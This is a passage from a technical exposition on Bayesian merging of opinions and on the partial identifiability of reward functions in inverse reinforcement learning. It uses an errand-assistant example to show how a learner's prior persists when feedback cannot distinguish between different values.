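Making the prior a thousand times smaller, from one in a million to one in a billion, increases the amount of feedback needed by only half. Making the options in each pair ten times more alike in privacy multiplies it by a hundred. A small prior therefore takes little feedback to overcome when the feedback is informative, but even a large prior grows slowly when it isn't. With ε = 0, ln(1/ε) is infinite, which is why Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* describes such a probability as one that only infinitely strong evidence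 could produce.

These figures are averages, and individual results vary. At k = 0.1, the log odds after 138 ratings have a standard deviation of about 5 nats, and in half of cases the true hypothesis still has less than even odds. The assistant needs about 256 ratings to have a 95% chance of reaching even odds. Getting from even odds to 99% takes another 4.6 nats, or 46 ratings on average.

Designers can also choose a very small ε without meaning to. A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives every neighbourhood some probability, but it gives weights above 5 a total probability of about one in 3.5 million.

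The quantity k also indicates how to define "near" for reward functions of arbitrary shape, for which distance between weights is not a useful measure. In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz proved a result for this case, assuming that observations are independent and come from the same distribution. If, for every k > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses whose expected log-likelihood per observation is within k nats of the truth's, then the posterior concentrates on distributions of data close to the true one. Even then, the system learns only the distribution of the feedback, which several reward functions may share.

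Cromwell's rule is therefore necessary but not sufficient for learning a person's values. A learner may keep a one-in-a-million chance that the person cares about privacy, but it can't learn whether she does if the two options in every pair she rates offer equal privacy.

### How much absolute continuity assumes

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires Q ≪ P for every event in an endless series of observations, and a prior that covers every neighbourhood may not be enough to ensure this. Suppose one team gives w₁ a bell-curve prior, while another spreads all its probability over the fractions, giving some to each. Both priors cover every neighbourhood, since every interval contains fractions, and the two teams' forecasts of the next rating converge. But if endless ratings would reveal w₁ exactly, the first team gives probability 0 to their revealing a fraction and the second gives probability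 1, so the teams' probabilities for the whole future stay at distance 1.

That example is contrived, but it raises the question of whether absolute continuity is a mild assumption that reasonable learners will normally satisfy, or one that already includes most of the agreement the theorem is supposed to prove. Economists and philosophers disagree on the answer.

Miller and Sanchirico argue that assuming absolute continuity means assuming most of the agreement it is used to prove. They grant that the assumption is plausible with finitely many outcomes, because a learner who gives some probability to each outcome satisfies it with respect to everyone else. They think people carry this intuition over to infinite sequences, where it fails. For example, someone who regards all sequences of heads and tails as equally likely is certain that the tosses are independent and the coin is fair. Her prior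 looks perfectly open-minded, yet it gives probability zero to any long-run share of heads other than one half.

They also describe a prior as a tree. Each node is a possible history of observations, where the learner assigns some probability to the next observation. Bayes' rule only translates between this tree and the prior over whole sequences, so it doesn't force two people's trees to become alike at later nodes. Suppose we fill in two trees for coin tosses at random, drawing the chance of heads at each node uniformly between 0 and 1. The two forecasts then differ by a third on average at both the first toss and the thousandth.

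*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) turns this idea into a theorem. Two priors drawn "randomly", under a very permissive definition of the word, have probability zero of merging even in the weak sense, which requires only that forecasts of the near future agree. Almost surely, each learner is certain of a set of sequences that the other considers impossible. Nobody chooses a prior by drawing it at random, so the theorem doesn't predict that two real teams will disagree. It does show that whether they come to agree after updating on the same data depends on structure their priors already share.

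Miller and Sanchirico's main target is the work of Kalai and Lehrer, who used the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to argue that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another and so end up in equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer had defended absolute continuity by appeal to a stronger condition, the *grain of truth*. A learner's probabilities P contain a grain of truth if

P = εQ + (1 − ε)R

where Q is the true process, R is anything else, and ε is positive. This is Cromwell's rule applied to whole processes. It has an attractive consequence: P gives every run of data at least ε times the probability that Q gives it, so the evidence can never favour Q over P by more than ln(1/ε) nats in total. Miller and Sanchirico reply that a learner can include only a numbered list of processes in this way, out of a far larger number of possible ones. To know that the truth is on the list, the learner must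 know a great deal before the first observation.

They concede one important exception in a note. If all learners assume that observations are independent draws from the same distribution, and only finitely many parameters are unknown, absolute continuity can be a reasonable assumption. Two teams that build the errand assistant with the same features, formula and noise are close to this case. The criticism applies to them once one team includes a feature that the other omits.

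### Consensus or polarisation

Nielsen and Stewart calculated what happens in such cases. They keep a minimal form of the condition: any finite run of evidence that learner P considers possible, learner Q must consider possible too. Beyond that, P may be partly incompatible with Q. A standard theorem, the Lebesgue decomposition, lets us write

P = δPₐ + (1 − δ)Pₛ

where Pₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pₛ is certain of something to which Q gives probability zero. If the evidence eventually settles every question, then P's probability that the two learners will merge is exactly δ, and P's probability that their distance will go to 1 is exactly 1 − δ. P gives probability zero to everything in between, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or goes up and down forever. This explains the simulation in the previous section in which the distance between the narrow-minded and the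 open-minded learner always ended near 0 or near 1. From the open-minded learner's side, δ was one half.

In an example closer to values, team A thinks there is a 70% chance that a person doesn't care about privacy at all (w₂ = 0), and spreads the other 30% over a bell curve of weights. Team B leaves privacy out, which implicitly fixes w₂ at 0. The teams otherwise use the same model, and the pairs vary independently in speed and privacy. Team A then gives a 70% chance to eventual consensus and a 30% chance to complete polarisation, while team B is certain of consensus.

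Nielsen and Stewart respond to the view that rational people who learn the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. They deny that rationality requires absolute continuity, and ask whose probabilities would set the standard. In large spaces, no single distribution has all others absolutely continuous with respect to it. They also doubt that the condition captures how close two opinions are, since it allows probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the same event but rules out 0.000001 and 0.

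Their argument against the optimistic view also applies to finite evidence, where absolute continuity doesn't help. Suppose two people give a claim G probabilities of 10% and 90%, and both agree that a coin is fair and that its toss has nothing to do with G. Both then give 50% to the statement "either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails". If the coin lands heads, the statement is then equivalent to G, so their probabilities for it become 10% and 90%. Neither has made a mistake or given anything probability zero.

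Savage's axioms permit opinions that are not countably additive, and Pomatto and colleagues show that for these opinions absolute continuity can also be too weak to guarantee merging. Such an opinion P can be a mixture of two different opinions, Q and R, that both agree with P about every finite run of data. Q is then absolutely continuous with respect to P, but no observation ever favours Q over R, so P never merges with Q. Pomatto and colleagues also prove that P merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it exactly when P is not a mixture of this kind. This problem matters more for Savage's theory of rational belief than for engineers, because a system that calculates with ordinary probability densities uses countably additive probabilities.

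They also connect merging with testing. If forecasters may announce only opinions with the merging property, there is a test that genuine experts will probably pass and that an uninformed but strategic forecaster can't be sure of passing. But a forecaster who knows nothing can, with high probability, pass any test that genuine experts will probably pass, whatever the data turn out to be, if forecasters may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms permit.

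### Uncertain evidence and shared regularities

Other results are more favourable to merging, though they still require compatible priors. In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, Huttegger (2015) addresses the objection that real evidence is rarely certain. Suppose the assistant asks aloud whether a plumber was better than the last one, and a bad microphone leaves it 80% sure that the answer was yes. Its probability that w₂ exceeds 1 would be 70% after a definite yes and 20% after a definite no, so it can take the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%. Philosophers call this *Jeffrey conditioning*, after Richard Jeffrey.

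Huttegger proves that opinions still merge when the uncertain evidence is "hard", which in this example means that both learners end up 80% sure of a yes. Opinions generally don't merge when the evidence is "soft", for example when the sound multiplies each learner's odds of a yes by the same factor, so learners with different priors end up with different probabilities of a yes. Stewart and Nielsen set out the theorem's conditions in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. One is a stricter form of absolute continuity, under which events that were improbable enough at the start must stay improbable through all the updates. Another is that each learner's future probabilities for the evidence must on average equal the present ones.

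Stewart and Nielsen extend the theorem to a learner who uses several priors instead of one. Suppose the learner starts with a finite list of priors that all give probability zero to the same events, and also considers every mixture of them. Under Huttegger's conditions, the updated probabilities across the whole set then converge. Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proved this for ordinary Bayesian updating in 1990. A developer who is unsure which of five priors to use can therefore keep all five, provided that they all give probability zero to the same events.

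Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, responds more directly to the complaint that absolute continuity has no clear meaning apart from merging itself. She considers learners whose priors a computer could calculate. For such a learner, a data stream is *algorithmically random* if it obeys the computably specifiable statistical laws that the learner is certain of. For example, if the learner is certain that a coin is fair, the proportion of heads in a random stream must approach one half, and the stream must show many other regularities. There are several definitions of algorithmic randomness, which differ in how many laws they include.

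Suppose every stream that is random for learner Q is also random for learner P. Zaffora Blando shows that under nearly all the standard definitions of randomness, this implies Q ≪ P, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem Q is certain that their opinions will merge. The exception is *weak 1-randomness*, which is so lenient that a random stream need not have the right share of heads. Agreement about randomness in this sense doesn't guarantee merging, and she leaves open whether it guarantees weak merging.

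This interprets absolute continuity as agreement about the regularities that the data will show, but it doesn't make the condition easier to meet. Under several of the definitions, agreement about randomness is a stronger requirement than absolute continuity. Miller and Sanchirico could accept the result and still say that it assumes a great deal of shared belief.

To look for conflicts, each team can write down the long-run patterns that its model makes certain, such as that the variance of the ratings will settle at 1, or that two pairs with the same difference in speed will get the same average rating. If the other team's model gives any of these patterns probability zero, the two models are at least partly incompatible.

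## Working out which differences in values the feedback can reveal

Even if a learner's prior rules nothing out, the learner may be unable to identify a person's values, because two different sets of values can produce exactly the same feedback. Skalse and colleagues offer a general method for finding out when this happens. The method assumes that the learner knows exactly how a person's feedback depends on her values. Real feedback models are guesses, so in practice feedback leaves at least as much ambiguity about her values as the method finds.

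### Grouping values by the feedback they produce

The method treats a source of feedback as a function f that maps the true reward function R to f(R), which is everything that unlimited feedback of that kind would show. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this feedback can distinguish R₁ from R₂. Reward functions with the same output therefore form a group, and the most a learner can find out is which group contains the true one. That group is the *identified set*. A feature of someone's values is *identified* if it is the same for every reward function in the identified set, and *unidentified* otherwise.

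The intended use is another function, g. For example, g(R) could be the best way to act according to R. The ambiguity is harmless for this use if, for every two reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In the previous section's example, each extra unit of speed came with half a unit less privacy in every pair the person rated. Unlimited ratings reveal only that w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 1.5, so the weights (2, 1), (1.5, 0) and (3, 3) belong to the same group. A service that is two units faster and one unit less private is worth 2w₁ − w₂ = 3 under all of them, so the assistant can safely accept it. The ambiguity is harmful for the service in that example that was one unit faster and three units less private, because the assistant should refuse it under (2, 1) and accept it under (1.5, 0). For weighted sums like these, the feedback determines the worth of a trade-off exactly when one can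 build that trade-off by scaling and adding the ones the person has rated.

Processing the data further cannot separate the reward functions within a group. If a complete description of how a person would act does not distinguish two reward functions, no statistic, summary or model that a developer computes from that description can distinguish them either.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

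In tasks with several steps, very different reward functions can share a group. A *state* is a situation the system can be in, an *action* is something it can do there, and the environment fixes the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* specifies how likely someone is to take each action in each state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

Now choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for states in which the task is over, and change the rewards to

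R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called *potential shaping*, and Φ is the potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it never affects which policies are optimal, because the added terms cancel. Going from s₀ through s₁ to s₂ adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) in the first step and, after discounting, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) in the second, so Φ(s₁) cancels. Over a complete run, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the system does.

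Suppose finding a plumber involves three states: *requested*, with potential 2; *quoted*, with potential 10; and *finished*, with potential 0. The discount γ is 0.9.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| requested → quoted, by asking for quotes | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 6 |
| requested → finished, by booking the first plumber found | 7 | 7 + 0 − 2 = 5 |
| quoted → finished, by booking the best plumber | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
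| quoted → finished, by giving up | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

Under R, asking for quotes and then booking the best plumber is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, while booking the first one found is worth 7. Under R′, the totals are 6 and 5. Both are lower by 2, the potential of the initial state, so asking for quotes is still better by 1. In the quoted state, booking is still better than giving up by 10. A demonstrator who makes mistakes would make each mistake equally often under R and R′, because the probability of a mistake depends on these differences in value.

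Yet R describes someone who finds collecting quotes a slight nuisance and wants a good plumber. Read literally, R′ describes someone who enjoys collecting quotes, gets nothing from having the plumber, and hates giving up.

When an action can lead by chance to several different states, a demonstrator's choices depend only on the average reward over those states. Moving reward between them therefore also leaves her behaviour unchanged, provided the average stays the same for every state and action. Skalse and colleagues call such a change *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state.

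For instance, the assistant can send a person's details to a booking site that keeps them private 90% of the time and sells them 10% of the time. The outcome is worth 2 to her if the site keeps them private and −8 if it sells them, so her average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1. For another person, the outcome is worth 0 if the site keeps his details private and 10 if it sells them. His average is also 1, and he would use this site exactly as often. With a site that sells details half the time, the averages would be −3 for her and 5 for him.

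If a result has probability zero, its reward doesn't affect the average, so any number would fit the feedback. For example, if the assistant learns only from a site that never sells details, rewards of −8 and a million for a sale fit equally well. The same problem arises when developers collect demonstrations in a simulator where some accident cannot happen. Once the system operates where the accident can happen, its estimate of how bad the accident would be comes from the prior or from the learning algorithm's default.

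### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out the groups for many sources. The table gives their results for demonstrations and comparisons. A *trajectory* is a complete course of events from an initial state, and a *fragment* is any stretch of one. A transition is *impossible* if its action never leads to its next state, and *unreachable* if the system can't get to it from any initial state. The last column assumes the system will operate in the environment where it learned.

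| Feedback, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves undetermined | Always enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who uses every optimal action and no others | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution, including all rewards on impossible transitions | Yes |
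| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards on impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all initial states; rewards on unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards on impossible transitions, the scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything about them except their order and which of them are zero | No |
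| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the scale, potential shaping with equal potentials in all initial states, and rewards on unreachable transitions; the full extent is an open problem | No |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The scale, potential shaping with equal potentials in all initial states, and rewards on unreachable transitions | Yes |

The noisily rational demonstrator from the first section chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage). The result is the same for another common model, in which the demonstrator also values variety in her actions. The entries for demonstrations assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy in every state. If it only watches her act, it learns nothing about rewards on transitions she can't reach. With an optimal demonstrator, the demonstrations also barely constrain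 the rewards in states that she could reach but never visits.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones under the Bradley–Terry formula, because the rate of mistakes shows how large the difference between two options is. If a person never makes a mistake, her choices show only which option is better. She might rank a plumber today above one tomorrow, and tomorrow above next week, but the three could be worth 10, 9 and 0 to her, or 10, 1 and 0. In both cases an even chance of today or next week is worth 5, so her rankings can't establish whether she would prefer that chance to a plumber tomorrow. Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula.

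Comparisons of fragments leave the least ambiguity about values because they can isolate a single step. In the plumber example, a rater could compare asking for quotes with doing nothing. With β = 1, she would choose asking for quotes 27% of the time under R and 99.8% of the time under R′. But this works only if she judges the step by itself and ignores the good plumber it leads to. If she compares whole trajectories from the requested state, R and R′ produce the same answers.

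Optimal demonstrations leave the most differences in values unresolved. They show that asking for quotes is better than booking the first plumber, but the gap could be 0.001 or 1,000. The table also describes their most favourable case, in which the demonstrator uses every optimal action. If she may leave some out, a reward of zero for everything fits whatever she does, because it makes every action optimal.

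In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine how much this matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring rewards from behaviour. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. Noisily rational demonstrations therefore determine the whole ranking in the environment where the learner observes them. There, R and R′ express the same preferences, so a developer need not care which one the system learns. Optimal demonstrations determine which policies are best but, except in the simplest environments, not how the others rank. That is a problem when a system can't find an optimal policy and has to use a worse one.

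### When the system works somewhere new

These guarantees no longer hold if the environment changes even slightly. Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's probabilities of leading to each state differ in the new environment, the action's average reward there can be any number, depending on which reward function in the group is used.

The proof amounts to solving two equations. Let a be the reward when the booking site keeps the details and b the reward when it sells them. The demonstrations fix 0.9a + 0.1b = 1. If the site now starts selling details 11% of the time, the average reward becomes 0.89a + 0.11b, and we can choose a and b to give this any value while still satisfying the first equation. For example, a = 21 and b = −179 give −1. The person's real rewards, 2 and −8, give 0.9. So after a change of one percentage point, two reward functions that fitted the old data equally well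 differ on whether the site is worth using at all.

Changing the discount has a similar effect. With γ = 0.5 in the plumber example, asking for quotes is worth 4 and booking the first plumber is worth 7 under R, but they are worth 6 and 5 under R′. With more extreme potentials, a much smaller change in the discount can reverse the choice. If the potential of the quoted state is −100 instead of 10, asking for quotes has a reward of −93 and booking the best plumber has a reward of 110. These rewards still fit all the behaviour observed at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89, however, they make the quotes worth −93 + 0.89 × 110 = 4.9, less than the 5 for booking the first plumber, while under R the quotes are still worth more, at 7.9 against 7.

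Skalse and Abate measure how bad this can get with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically, and at 1 they rank them in exactly opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function sacrifices little reward as measured by the other. They prove that, after any change in the transition probabilities, every group of reward functions that produce the same demonstrations contains pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to it. The same holds after any change in the discount, as long as the system's actions affect which state comes next.

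These are worst cases, and the smaller the change, the more extreme the rewards must be to produce them. For the booking site, the two rewards would have to differ by more than 100 to reverse the decision, whereas the person's real rewards differ by 10. A learner that assigns such rewards a low probability would not reverse its decision about a site whose rate of sales rose from 10% to 11%. Skalse and Abate argue more generally that if the true reward function probably belongs to some limited class, such as simple functions, and the algorithm always picks from that class when it can, then only the ambiguity within the class matters. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on a belief about values that can't be checked against the feedback.

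Designers sometimes restrict rewards to depend only on the state and the action. S′-redistribution is then impossible on its own, but it can still be combined with shaping, because one can add γ times the average potential of the next state and subtract Φ(s). That average depends on the transition probabilities, so the rewards may stop being equivalent when those probabilities change. The restriction also doesn't fit the values of anyone who cares whether a site sells her details, unless the states record past sales.

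### Learning from people whose plans change

The results so far assume exponential discounting, in which a person gives a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ. It is the only kind of discounting under which the passage of time alone never changes a person's preferences. Behavioural research suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying the membership seems worthwhile. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home, which is worth 0, looks better. A *resolute*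 person exercises anyway. A *naïve* person buys the membership and then goes home, and a *sophisticated* one foresees this and never buys it.

Suppose Ana and Ben are both naïve. Ana has these rewards, while Ben gets 1 from buying a membership, −1 from exercising, and nothing afterwards. To both of them, buying looks better than not buying by 1, and exercising looks worse than going home by 1, so they behave identically, even in how often they make mistakes. Now an assistant learns from their behaviour and plans on their behalf with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9. If it has the right rewards, it calculates that exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to Ana and −1 to Ben, so it should encourage her and leave him alone. But it cannot tell from their behaviour which of them it is dealing with.

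Skalse and Abate prove that this is typical of tasks with a limited number of steps. They study noisy versions of the resolute, naïve and sophisticated person, and assume that the learner is given the person's type and exact discount function. In nearly every environment, for any true reward function, there is another that leads to the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the person discounts the first step by exactly γ, which for k = 1 means γ = 0.5. Even then, the problem arises in some environments if her weights differ from γᵗ at later steps. A more realistic model of human discounting is therefore not enough to recover what a person would want if she discounted consistently.

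### Adding sources and environments

Developers can reduce the ambiguity by collecting more varied feedback. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources always reveals more than either alone, provided that each can distinguish some reward functions the other can't. But they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. No source in their table reveals anything about transitions that can't happen in that environment, so developers would have to use another environment or ask about those transitions hypothetically.

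Watching the same person in a second environment can help a lot. In the booking example, if one site sells details 10% of the time and another sells them 50% of the time, there are two equations, 0.9a + 0.1b = 1 and 0.5a + 0.5b = −3. Their only solution is a = 2 and b = −8.

A second discount can separate R from R′ in a similar way. At γ = 0.9, a noisily rational demonstrator with rewards R favours the quotes by 1. A second demonstrator with the same rewards but γ = 0.5 favours booking the first plumber by 3. The gap shifts by 4 because the second demonstrator multiplies the value of being in the quoted state by 0.5 instead of 0.9. That value must therefore be 4/0.4 = 10, as R implies. Under R′ it would be 0, and the second demonstrator would still favour the quotes. A constant added to both options in the requested state remains undetermined, because it does not affect any choice between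 them.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the extreme case, in which the learner can set any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions and then watch how the person behaves. This learner can recover the person's reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, and the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. If it must choose from a fixed list of environments instead, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

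Developers may not need such freedom, which they rarely have. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two environments are typically enough to determine the rewards up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a checkable condition for when this holds. Both papers assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, and that demonstrators value variety in their own actions.

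Each demonstrator's policy determines the reward of every action in every state, up to one unknown number per state, which is how much being in that state is worth to her. Because the two demonstrators share the same rewards, their expressions for each reward must be equal. With |S| states and |A| actions, this gives |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, since adding the same amount to every reward changes nobody's behaviour. The rewards are determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent. The rank is very sensitive to small errors, so Rolland and colleagues derive a separate condition for when the developer has only estimates of the transition probabilities.

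The assumption of shared rewards is hard to satisfy when the demonstrators are people. A developer can watch one person in two settings, but will probably need two people to get two different discounts, and must then assume that they differ only in patience.

Some ambiguity also remains no matter how many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes an *exogenous* variable, one that changes independently of the rest of the state and of anything the demonstrators do, such as the weather, customer demand or stock prices. If a person loves sunny days but can't influence the weather, her choices can't show how much she loves them. This is harmless as long as the system can't influence the weather either. It would not be harmless if a system traded enough stock to move prices, which the people it learned from could never do.

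Because the reward function often can't be fully identified, Rolland and colleagues also study the weaker goal of acting optimally in one new environment. They give a condition under which every reward function that fits the demonstrators in the old environments leads to an optimal policy in the new one, even though the reward remains ambiguous. A developer who knows the new environment's transition probabilities in advance can use this condition to check whether a planned deployment is safe from that ambiguity.

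## Calculating how much of the learned value is still the prior

When the reward functions in the identified set disagree about what to do, the learner's opinion about which one is right comes from its prior. We can calculate that opinion, and also how much of the prior remains when feedback only slightly favours the right answer.

### The conditional prior

Suppose two quantities together describe a person's values: φ, which determines the distribution of the feedback, and ψ, which covers everything else. For a fixed φ, changing ψ doesn't change the probability of any feedback D, so P(D | φ, ψ) = P(D | φ). Bayes' rule for ψ, with φ held fixed, then gives

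p(ψ | φ, D) = p(ψ | φ) × P(D | φ, ψ) / P(D | φ) = p(ψ | φ)

The distribution p(ψ | φ) is the *conditional prior*, the learner's initial opinion about ψ if someone had told it φ and nothing more. No feedback changes it. Since the learner doesn't know φ exactly, it averages the conditional prior over its posterior for φ:

p(ψ | D) = ∫ p(ψ | φ) p(φ | D) dφ

The feedback D appears on the right only in p(φ | D), so the learner updates its beliefs about ψ only by learning φ and then applying a rule that was already in its prior.

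*Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) gives a small example with three possible values. In a version adapted to the errand assistant, a person with values a₁ approves a certain kind of booking half the time, and a person with values a₂ or a₃ approves it a third of the time. Suppose the prior probabilities are 20%, 60% and 20%. After one approval they become 27%, 55% and 18%. If the person approves a third of these bookings in the long run, the probabilities tend to 0%, 75% and 25%. Feedback can rule out a₁, but a₂ stays three times as probable as a₃, as in the prior.

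San Martín and González conclude that it is better to merge a₂ and a₃ into one hypothesis than to calculate separate posteriors for them. This is sensible advice for a statistician who only wants to describe the data, but a system that acts on the person's behalf may not be able to follow it, because a₂ and a₃ may require different actions. In *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, Florens and Simoni (2021) say that one reason to keep a distinction the data can't settle is that the loss from a bad decision may depend on it.

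It isn't always possible to separate out a ψ, and counting unknowns doesn't reliably show whether one exists. *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models* (Gustafson, 2009) discusses two imperfect medical tests used in three populations. The model has nine unknowns and the data supply nine independent proportions, yet the data don't determine the unknowns. The conclusion still holds in such cases. With unlimited data, the posterior over all the unknowns is the prior restricted to the combinations that fit the data, and rescaled.

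### From Kadane to Poirier

Bayesian statisticians took some time to agree on how much unidentifiability matters. *Bayesian identifiability* quotes Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". He was right in that Bayes' rule always returns a posterior if the prior's probabilities add up to 1. *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian* describes a long debate in which statisticians at first disagreed even about whether identification concerned the prior, the likelihood or the posterior.

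Joseph Kadane argued in 1974 that identification is a property of the likelihood (the feedback model) and is therefore the same for Bayesians and non-Bayesians. Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, trace the conditional-prior result back at least to Kadane.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, says that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1, but that for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. A designer can't avoid this by staying neutral and treating all pairs of weights as equally likely, however large. If the learner can tell from the ratings only that w₁ + w₂ = 3, the posterior spreads evenly along an infinite line. It then can't be rescaled to add up to 1, so the learner has no average weights to act on.

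### Two learners that agree about every rating

Suppose two versions of the errand assistant, A and B, learn only from pairs in which the first option is one unit faster and one unit more private than the second (Δx₁ = Δx₂ = 1). Each rating is then w₁ + w₂ plus noise. A's prior has average weights of 1 for speed and 0 for privacy, and B's has the reverse. In both priors, the two weights are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

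Here φ is the sum w₁ + w₂, and ψ can be the difference w₁ − w₂. Both learners start with the same bell curve for the sum, with mean 1 and variance 2, so they give identical probabilities to every event in an endless series of ratings. The total variation distance between their predictions is 0 before the first rating and stays 0, so they fully satisfy the conclusion of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

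Now they face a choice with Δx = (1, −1), an option that is one unit faster and one unit less private than the alternative. Its value relative to the alternative is w₁ − w₂, which A expects to be +1 and B expects to be −1. For bell curves with equal variances, the sum and the difference are independent, so learning the sum changes neither expectation, however many ratings they see. A still gives a 76% chance that the option is better, and B gives 24%.

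The same calculation works for any other option. If the option has differences Δx₁ and Δx₂, the learners' estimates of its value always differ by Δx₁ − Δx₂, so they agree only when its gain in speed equals its gain in privacy. More ratings of the same kind can't show which learner is right, though other questions could.

### How beliefs move without evidence

A developer who watched A and B learn might not notice a problem. Suppose the true weights are 2 for speed and 1 for privacy, and the first 100 ratings average 3. Learner A's estimates go from (1, 0) to about (2, 1), which happens to be right, while B's go from (0, 1) to about (1, 2). In both learners, the variance of each weight falls from 1 to about 0.5, so both weights seem to respond to the evidence. The ratings raised each learner's estimate of the total by about 2, and each learner divided the increase equally between the weights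 because its prior gave them the same variance.

The division depends on the prior. Suppose learner C starts with A's average weights but is fairly sure about speed (variance 0.1) and unsure about privacy (variance 1.9). C has the same bell curve for the sum as A and B, so it makes the same predictions about ratings. But when the total is higher than expected, C divides the increase in proportion to the variances, attributing 95% of it to privacy.

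| Learner | Average weights before any ratings | Value of the new choice before | Average weights after 100 ratings | Value of the new choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | +1 | (2.0, 1.0) | +1.0 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | (1.0, 2.0) | −1.0 |
| C | (1, 0) | +1 | (1.1, 1.9) | −0.8 |

Before any feedback, A and C agreed that the new option was worth +1, which is correct for this person. The same 100 ratings did not change A's estimate but moved C's to −0.8. The ratings gave C information about the difference between the weights only because C's prior linked that difference to their sum. Florens and Simoni state the general rule that data can inform a learner about an unidentified quantity only if the prior makes that quantity depend on an identified one.

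Poirier's result applies even to C, but for a different quantity. In C's prior, the combination 1.9w₁ − 0.1w₂ is independent of the sum, so C's average for it stays at 1.9 after any number of ratings, while the true value is 3.7.

In another example in *Bayesian identifiability*, the data depend only on the size of an unknown number a, not on its sign. For instance, an assistant might see how strongly a person reacts to something without seeing whether she likes or hates it. Suppose its prior for a is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, which gives an 84% chance that a is positive, meaning she likes it. If the strength turns out to be 2, then a is either 2 or −2. The prior's density is about 55 times higher at 2, so the assistant becomes 98% sure that she likes it. If the strength is 0.5, it becomes only 73% sure. In both cases, the prior alone determines how the probability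 is split between liking and hating, because the data don't depend on the sign of a.

San Martín and González note that making the prior more concentrated never turns such a quantity into an identified one. A prior can do that only by giving some values probability zero, for example by assuming that nobody dislikes the thing in question. They call such constraints "dogmatic". Florens and Simoni describe an exception in models with infinitely many unknowns. There, a prior can link a general setting, such as how much a function tends to vary, so closely to the function itself that learning the function reveals the setting, although this still depends on a link that the modeller chose.

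Economists have often taken a difference between the prior and the posterior as a sign that the data were informative. Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2011) criticise this practice for models of entire economies in *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*. In one of their examples, a discount factor (how much people value the future relative to the present) doesn't affect the distribution of the data. But the model requires the economy to have a single stable path, which limits the combinations of the discount factor with other parameters. Learning the other parameters can therefore shift the posterior for the discount factor. Koop and colleagues show that a posterior can differ from its prior in this way even when the designer made all the priors independent. Learner C is a simple case, since its two weights were independent but their sum and difference were not.

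### The limit with plentiful feedback

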